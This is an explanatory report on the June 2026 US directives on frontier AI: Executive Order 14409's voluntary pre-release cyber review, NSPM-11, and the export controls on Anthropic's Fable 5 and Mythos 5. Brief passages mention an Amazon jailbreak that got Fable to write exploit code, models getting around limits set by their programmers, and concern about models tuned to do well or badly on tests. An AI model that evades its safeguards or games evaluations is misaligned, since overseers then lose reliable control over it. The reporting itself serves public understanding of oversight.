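# Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11: the Trump administration's June 2026 directives on frontier AI

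## What are the two documents, and what led to them?

Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) are directives on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed three days apart in June 2026. Both concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, including what access the government may have to a powerful model before other organisations get it. The memorandum is about how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI.

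Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 5 June. Much of it directs agencies to harden government networks, form a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate finding and patching software flaws, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, the disputed part, sets up a voluntary scheme for AI developers. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and a model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, chiefly to protect critical infrastructure.

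The memorandum followed on 5 June, and the White House published it as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the "national security enterprise", its term for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, to adopt frontier models faster and from several suppliers. No company may keep the ability to block, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Pentagon must update its policy on autonomous weapons, and a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject lapses. The official compilation of presidential documents dates the memorandum to 5 June (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence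 in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026), though some accounts, including *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), give 6 June.

### What legal force the two documents have

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to executive branch officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that he can. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has, either under Article II of the Constitution, which establishes the presidency, or because Congress has delegated it to him.

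Neither document could create a new power over AI companies, and neither names a statute under which an agency could compel a developer to hand over a model. The order binds officials such as the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, not companies such as Anthropic. The memorandum also binds officials, but it affects companies that sell to the government, because a firm that wants the Pentagon's business has to accept the Pentagon's terms. Both texts preserve whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the order's voluntary review does not rule out the government using a different power.

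A national security presidential memorandum is similar to an executive order. Presidents began to rely on national security directives after the Second World War, and each administration has tended to rename them. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), the Justice Department advised that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the document's title.

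A statute requires the government to print executive orders in the Federal Register, its daily official journal, unless they affect only federal agencies and their staff. But national security directives often stay classified for years or decades. The White House released NSPM-11 in full, but the memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text does not contain the whole policy.

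Both documents stay in force after Trump leaves office unless a president changes or rescinds them, which takes only a signature. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI safety. Congress can override a directive that rests on power it delegated. It can also refuse to fund the directive, which matters here because both documents make their tasks subject to available appropriations. Both also state that they create no right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the government had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. It could still challenge an agency's action, since, as Richards notes, courts can set aside action taken under an executive order if it conflicts with a statute.

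### The offices that carry them out

Six offices appear repeatedly in the history of the two documents. The table shows each office's place in government and its role in each document.

| Office | What it is | Role in the order | Role in the memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Pentagon | Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models | Helps write testing methods; works with companies to secure their models |
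| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; defends civilian federal networks | Issues directives to civilian agencies; helps design the review framework | None by name |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements | None by name; its parent institute advises | None by name |
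| National Cyber Director | Head of the White House's cyber policy office, Sean Cairncross | Advises on the clearinghouse and on which models to cover | Reviews security strategy and testing methods before publication |
| President's science adviser | Formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Advises on the review framework and on which models to cover | Helps plan computing capacity; reviews testing methods |
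| Treasury | Finance department, under Secretary Scott Bessent | Forms the clearinghouse; helps design the review framework | Contributes to a joint security strategy |

Treasury is an odd choice because it has no history as the government's software-security office. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, usually do this work. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a technology industry source asked what expertise Treasury had in the area. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the explanation may be Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had come to play an outsized part in the White House's AI policy that spring.

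CAISI's absence is also odd. The commerce secretary had designated it as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI, and by May 2026 it had more experience examining unreleased models than the order's drafters acknowledged. The order mentions only NIST, as one of several bodies to consult, and leaves the decisive finding to the NSA. The commerce secretary is not among the memorandum's fifteen addressees.

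### A deregulatory start

For its first fifteen months, the administration treated regulation as the chief threat to American AI. Three days after rescinding Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to Klare, told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that the United States was in a race for global dominance, mainly with China, and would win it by innovating faster and removing rules that slowed private companies.

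Later steps continued this approach. In July 2025 Trump also signed an order against ideological bias in the AI models that federal agencies use. On 11 December he ordered his science office to recommend federal legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, as The Daily Signal reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). A proposed national framework for Congress came out in March 2026.

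Government testing of models never stopped, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed research and testing agreements in August 2024, under Biden, and according to MeriTalk, the Trump administration renegotiated them to fit its own priorities. The administration had dropped the idea of mandatory testing but kept voluntary testing, and its later policies maintained that distinction.

### Claude Mythos

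On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of its ability to find flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that in the weeks before the announcement Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering.

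Three of the cases illustrate the jump. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos chained several weaknesses to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic had reported all three, and the maintainers had patched them.

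Anthropic itself then chose who would get the model. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials, but no formal procedure gave them a place in the release sequence. Section 3 of the order closely resembles Anthropic's arrangement, with selected defenders getting access before everyone else, but it puts the government first.

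Mythos triggered the directives, but some of the thinking behind them was older. The National Cyber Director's office had been discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on it had begun before Mythos came out. Klare cites other pressures, including evidence that advanced models had gotten around limits set by their programmers. He also points out that restricting one model could not solve the problem for long, because other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or soon would.

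### Testing agreements and talk of approval

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow government evaluators to examine models before and after public release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

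The administration was still undecided about the second track, a possible executive order. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before. The options included a formal government review of all new models. Some officials preferred a weaker option that would let the government see new models first but not block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further than anyone had in public. He told an interviewer that future models might have to go through a process and be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

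That comparison implied a licensing system, since the Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly tamped down Hassett's comments inside the administration, and the drafters rewrote the text to rule out mandatory licensing. According to Tech Policy Press, this did not satisfy David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI "czar", who still advised him from outside the government. Sacks told a senior official that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

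### The signing that Trump called off

The White House showed a draft to industry representatives late on Tuesday 19 May. The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and added that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Other explanations come mostly from unnamed sources. Axios reported that Sacks, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and one of its sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China,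 and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory. Another reason, reported by Politico and repeated in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was that the top chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. These accounts are compatible, and no public evidence shows which reason mattered most.

Industry and Trump's political base were both divided. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged Trump to go further and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

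The procedure was also unusual. Draft orders normally circulate among agencies for comment, then go to the Justice Department for legal review, and any disagreements are written up before the draft reaches the president. Here a few phone calls undid a finished draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein objected to this more than to the outcome. They granted that the draft had drawbacks. Companies that waited 90 days would release their models later than those that didn't, and CAISI might lack the staff to review them all, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who helped choose trusted partners could also favor particular companies. But they thought these drawbacks were worth accepting, because without an order the government would still seek access to powerful models, but through back channels and on terms it made up case by case.

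The draft did not adequately answer Sacks's worry. The licensing disclaimer limits how agencies can use section 3, but it doesn't prevent a later president from issuing a different order, Congress from passing a statute, or officials from applying informal pressure. Whether the review stays voluntary depends on how officials act once it is in place.

### From the May draft to the June order

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put the matter off indefinitely. Aides worked through the weekend before a high-level meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the revised order that night, and aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the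 AI Executive Order*. He signed it the same day, this time with no ceremony planned.

The signed order differs little from the May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full. The drafters shortened the review window from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days". The Record reported that industry leaders had pressed for 14. The drafters also added the secretary of commerce to the list of people to consult, above the director of NIST, and made a few changes of style. Everything else of substance was already in the draft, including the classified threshold, the NSA director's role and the sentence that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

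Several accounts of the bargaining suggest a bigger retreat from the May draft than the signed order shows. The Record described the original 90 days as mandated, but they were not. A source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing the shorter window, a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and a scope limited to advanced models. Only the shorter window was a change from the May draft. Sacks and his allies had either won the other two before 21 May or kept them when the text came up again.

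The White House played down the order, writing in a social media post, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic welcomed the order and offered to help carry it out. Outside readers disagreed about how much it changed. Klare saw a "more cautious, custodial stance", while CSIS, a Washington think tank, titled its analysis *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* and concluded that the accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were still in charge. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), judged that the order broadly continued the existing reliance on voluntary testing. That last reading fits the order's text best. CAISI was already testing unreleased models by agreement, and the order added a presidential instruction to do something similar for cyber capabilities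 by 1 August, with an intelligence agency deciding which models were covered.

The memorandum grew out of a different argument. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists this step. But the Pentagon was also in court with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Klare reads the memorandum's contract terms as an attempt to stop any other supplier from setting such conditions.

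## How does the order's pre-release review work on paper?

Section 3 of the order takes up less than a page of the Federal Register and instructs only officials. The Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

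Section 3 is a plan for a review, and it leaves most of the working details to the framework. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The order's text is public, however, and it settles some points that press accounts often got wrong.

### The benchmark and the threshold

Paragraph (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, scored the same way for every model so the results can be compared. A cyber benchmark might measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it, as Claude Mythos did. The order lists no tests and requires only that the process be classified, that the agencies keep it up to date, and that they set a threshold at which a model becomes a covered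 frontier model.

It is unclear who would run the tests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that developers would test their own. Under the order, the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which suggests that the government does the testing and passes on what it chooses. Both could happen. In either case, a company dealing with a classified evaluation may need staff with security clearances, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advice to clients from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. Because officials decide what to share, a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

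The order gives no reason for the secrecy, but it may be meant to stop developers from training a model to do well or badly on the tests, and to keep foreign intelligence services from learning which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Much of the burden falls on developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the criteria, and that the public won't get the chance to comment that usually comes with a new federal standard. Foreign developers would also be submitting an unreleased model to an American spy agency, and their own governments might object. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling anyone outside the process.

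### The NSA decides and Commerce advises

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives. That list omits two departments named at the start of section 3, Treasury and Commerce. Treasury helps build the benchmark and design the framework but has no stated role in the determination. The three lead departments consult Commerce, through NIST, while they design the benchmark and the framework, but the text gives it no further role.

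Section 3 doesn't put NIST in charge of anything, although the law firm K&L Gates suggests in *Balancing Innovation And Risk* (2026) that the framework would operate "through NIST oversight". Davis Wright Tremaine more cautiously predicts that CAISI will play a meaningful part because so much of the government's expertise in testing models is there. The order allows this, since the lead departments may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", but CAISI would take part at their invitation.

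The NSA is a natural choice for a classified test of hacking ability. It also has its own interest in the results, since a model that finds unknown flaws is as useful for spying on foreign networks as for defending American ones. The order doesn't state what the government's access is for, but the Congressional Research Service took the aim to be giving agencies time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". A developer expecting only a safety check would therefore want to read the terms on use carefully.

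The sentence that gives the NSA director this power is also ambiguous. It reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", and it follows an instruction to determine the threshold. Read literally, it has the director set the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model meets it. Paragraph (b) doesn't resolve this, because it has developers take that question to "the Federal Government" without naming an agency. Lawyers have mostly assumed that the director does both. Arnold & Porter, for example, writes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the NSA has the final say over which models meet the threshold. That reading is more workable, since it would be hard for one office to apply a secret threshold that another office had set and could change.

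### What a developer may do

Paragraph (b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework. All three are options.

A developer may ask whether a model is covered, even one still "under development", so companies don't have to wait until training ends. It's less clear whether the NSA could designate a model without being asked. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reads the text as letting the agency designate any emerging model. But the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model it didn't have, and the designation alone would not oblige the developer to do anything.

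If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't set the terms for any of these, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine them closely before opting in. The Congressional Research Service expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results (findings from people hired to attack a model or make it misbehave). It also warned that collecting such details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

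The developer may also work with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. It suggests that infrastructure operators and other companies approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

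A place on the list could be valuable, because a bank that gets a powerful model two months before its competitors can find and patch its own flaws while theirs stay exposed. Ropes & Gray foresaw a tiered system in which some companies have preferential access to the most capable models. Just Security argues that the leading developers benefit from the arrangement being voluntary, because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's responsible partners while smaller companies struggle to catch up. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Their involvement is weak evidence of favouritism, since a voluntary scheme would be hard to design without the companies expected to join it. The lack of any published criteria is more worrying, because outsiders would be unable to tell whether companies had been chosen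 fairly.

Section 2 also provides a route to covered frontier models outside the selection process. It tells CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access "where appropriate". CISA's directives were due on 2 July, a month before the agencies had to define "covered frontier model".

### Thirty days before what?

Many accounts describe the review as taking place in the 30 days before a model's public release, which is accurate but leaves out a stage. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities, reported that the signed order had cut the review from 90 days before public release to 30. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* said companies would share previews with the government "before they are released to the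 public".

The order places the 30 days before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, and the public only later, if at all. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner too.

The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows the partner phase, so a model can take longer to reach the open market than the headline figure suggests. The order places no limit on the partner phase, and Just Security points out that a developer and the government could in principle keep a model within a small circle of partners indefinitely. This is plausible, since Anthropic had already held Mythos back from general release without any order.

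The wording also fits badly with a developer that plans to release a model directly to the public, because there is no earlier release to "other trusted partners" to count back from. Officials would presumably ask the developer to add a partner release.

### An invented model, from first enquiry to launch

Suppose a developer called Alder is training Alder 4, a model that is unusually good at programming, and decides to take every option in section 3. The dates below are made up. The only time period the order specifies for these steps is the maximum of 30 days.

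| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the order leaves undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 August | Alder asks whether its half-trained model is covered | Which office takes the question, and how soon it must answer |
| 24 August | The NSA director finds that the model is covered | Whether Alder sees its results or can contest them; whether the finding still applies once training is finished |
| 1 September | Alder gives the government access | Which agencies may use the model; whether they get a copy or only a connection to it; whether its safeguards are switched off |
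| 1 October | The 30 days end and Alder releases the model to 20 trusted partners | Who qualifies as a partner; who prevails if Alder and the officials disagree; whether the government keeps its access |
| 1 October to 16 November | The partners look for flaws in their own systems and fix them | How long early access lasts, and on what terms |
| 16 November | Alder launches the model to the public | What happens if officials want more time; whether an improved version needs a new review |

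Alder launches 98 days after its first enquiry and 76 days after the government received the model. The order's time limit applies to 30 of those days. The rest depend on how quickly officials answer and how long the partner phase runs. A company with a close competitor would care more about those two things than about the cut from 90 days to 30, which the White House and the industry fought over in May.

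The finding of 24 August might be the hardest part to get right. A model can gain abilities late in training, and developers often improve a model after release by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem. If Alder 4 had fallen just below the threshold in August and risen above it in October, section 3 would not require Alder to ask again.

Alder could also have stopped at any point without penalty under the order. For example, it could have ended its work with the NSA on 25 August and put the model on sale. Levi and colleagues warn, however, that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners themselves. Arnold & Porter similarly says that because the order doesn't specify consequences for not taking part, agencies have room to create their own incentives.

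### What the review does not reach

The threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI's voluntary agreements also focus on biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the order leaves that work in place without adding to it.

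The threshold only determines which models go through the special release sequence. Section 3 sets no further standard for covered models, such as a score that would make them safe enough to release or a list of problems that the developer has to fix.

Suppose that in September the NSA finds that Alder 4 can break into a power company's control systems without human help. Officials can tell Alder and urge it to strengthen the model's safeguards, delay the launch or pick partners in the electricity industry. If Alder refuses, section 3 gives them no further options. This gap was apparently deliberate. The day before the cancelled signing in May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would postpone deciding what to do if vetting found a model dangerous. Mitchell's sources were unnamed, but the signed text matches their account.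 The sources also described stronger proposals, including one that would have made review before release a condition of government contracts.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways a dangerous model could be released despite the review process. A major developer might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order doesn't require anyone to report whether any of this has happened.

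Despite these limits, the Section 3 review can still help the government prepare for dangerous models, though it is less suited to preventing their release. If the government learns in September what a model due out in November can do, it has time to patch its own networks and warn others, even if it can't stop the launch.

### What section 3(c) rules out

The White House relied on paragraph (c) to answer fears of licensing. Under it, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" any mandatory requirement for a licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute new AI models. Those activities cover most of what a developer does with a model.

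But the disclaimer only bars officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. It doesn't forbid them to license AI models under some other power, as a sentence beginning "No agency shall require" would have. Several summaries blur this difference. K&L Gates calls the paragraph an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing. The White House fact sheet omits the words "in this section", which makes the disclaimer sound wider than it is.

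Section 5 makes the limit plain. It preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, so they keep whatever power they already had over AI models before the order. Most executive orders contain this language, so there is no reason to think the drafters aimed it at AI companies.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought paragraph (c) gave developers substantial protection. Writing about the May draft, in which the paragraph is identical, they argued that the drafters had foreseen the complaint about back-door licensing and answered it in the text. They described the order as "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime". Their argument has some merit. If an NSA official wrote to Alder that under Executive Order 14409 it could not launch without approval, Alder's lawyers could reply by quoting the order. Officials work for the president, and his written statement that he did not mean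 to create a licensing system carries weight in arguments between agencies. The administration's public position has also stayed the same. When the White House unveiled another AI order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

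Others think that paragraph (c) gives developers very little. Just Security argues that a licensing system would have needed a statute anyway, which would mean that the president never had the power the paragraph gives up.

Commentators also worried about informal pressure to participate. A&O Shearman expected that participation might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Ropes & Gray thought that a voluntary scheme with broad participation could become the standard that everyone is expected to meet. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the fear remained that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. By October, Conner was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system.

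Paragraph (c) does not address most of these pressures. If the Pentagon told Alder that it would buy only models that had gone through the review, it would be setting a condition of sale, and Alder could still release its model to everyone else. If officials only let Alder know that a refusal would disappoint them, Alder would have no requirement to challenge.

The other laws that section 5 preserves matter even more. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the commerce secretary keeps a list of controlled items and can prohibit unauthorised exports of them. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It is disputed whether the law allows this, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an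 Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". But Commerce's letter imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense, and paragraph (c) did not prevent this because Commerce was not relying on section 3.

So the narrower reading of paragraph (c) is better. The paragraph stops officials from using section 3 to make the review compulsory but protects developers from little else. Section 3 is therefore a poor guide to which agency a developer should worry about. The NSA decides which models are covered but can't use section 3 to keep a covered model off the market. Commerce has only an advisory role in the review, but it administers the export controls that took two models offline.

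## Was the review voluntary when new models came out in June and July 2026?

The order gave officials until 1 August to set up the review, but developers kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released two on 9 June, OpenAI previewed a family of three on 26 June, and Google announced three on 21 July, including one built for cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI let the government see their models before release, and Google did the same with its cybersecurity model. None of these models went through a section 3 review, because the agencies had not finished the benchmark or the framework. Officials improvised instead, and used legal force only against Anthropic.

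### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with filters that block dangerous requests, including many about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of its Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic try to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

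Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

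David Sacks gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its two statements on the controls.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available.

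Business customers had a further problem because many had built Fable into their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to look for any internal tool, sales platform or automated process that sent requests to either model. The firm described the letter as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

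### The law that Commerce relied on

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. These let the department notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment.

Bloomberg published Anthropic's letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review found the first an odd choice. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals of all countries. Commerce also did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

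It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would probably qualify. But Fable's users send requests over the internet and get answers without receiving the weights, and Commerce had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because the existing controls had not traditionally reached foreigners who use American software online.

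Commerce could have replied that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a practice Anthropic itself had often complained about. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks, though Harvard Law Review objects that the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew them.

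### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, while Fable stayed offline. He attached a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended the exemption to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

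Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

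Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help evaluators, computing power for their tests and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

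Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, much of which did predate the controls. But from 30 June, it risked losing the right to sell its current models to foreigners if it didn't work with officials on future ones, so its participation in any review was barely voluntary.

Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak justified the controls. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that had imposed the controls, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

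### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. An unnamed source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic lost its models. In the last week of June, the government asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The same source said the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

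OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its announcement of 26 June, that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, fell short of the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not built a complete, working attack without human help. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks.

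About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on the first day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

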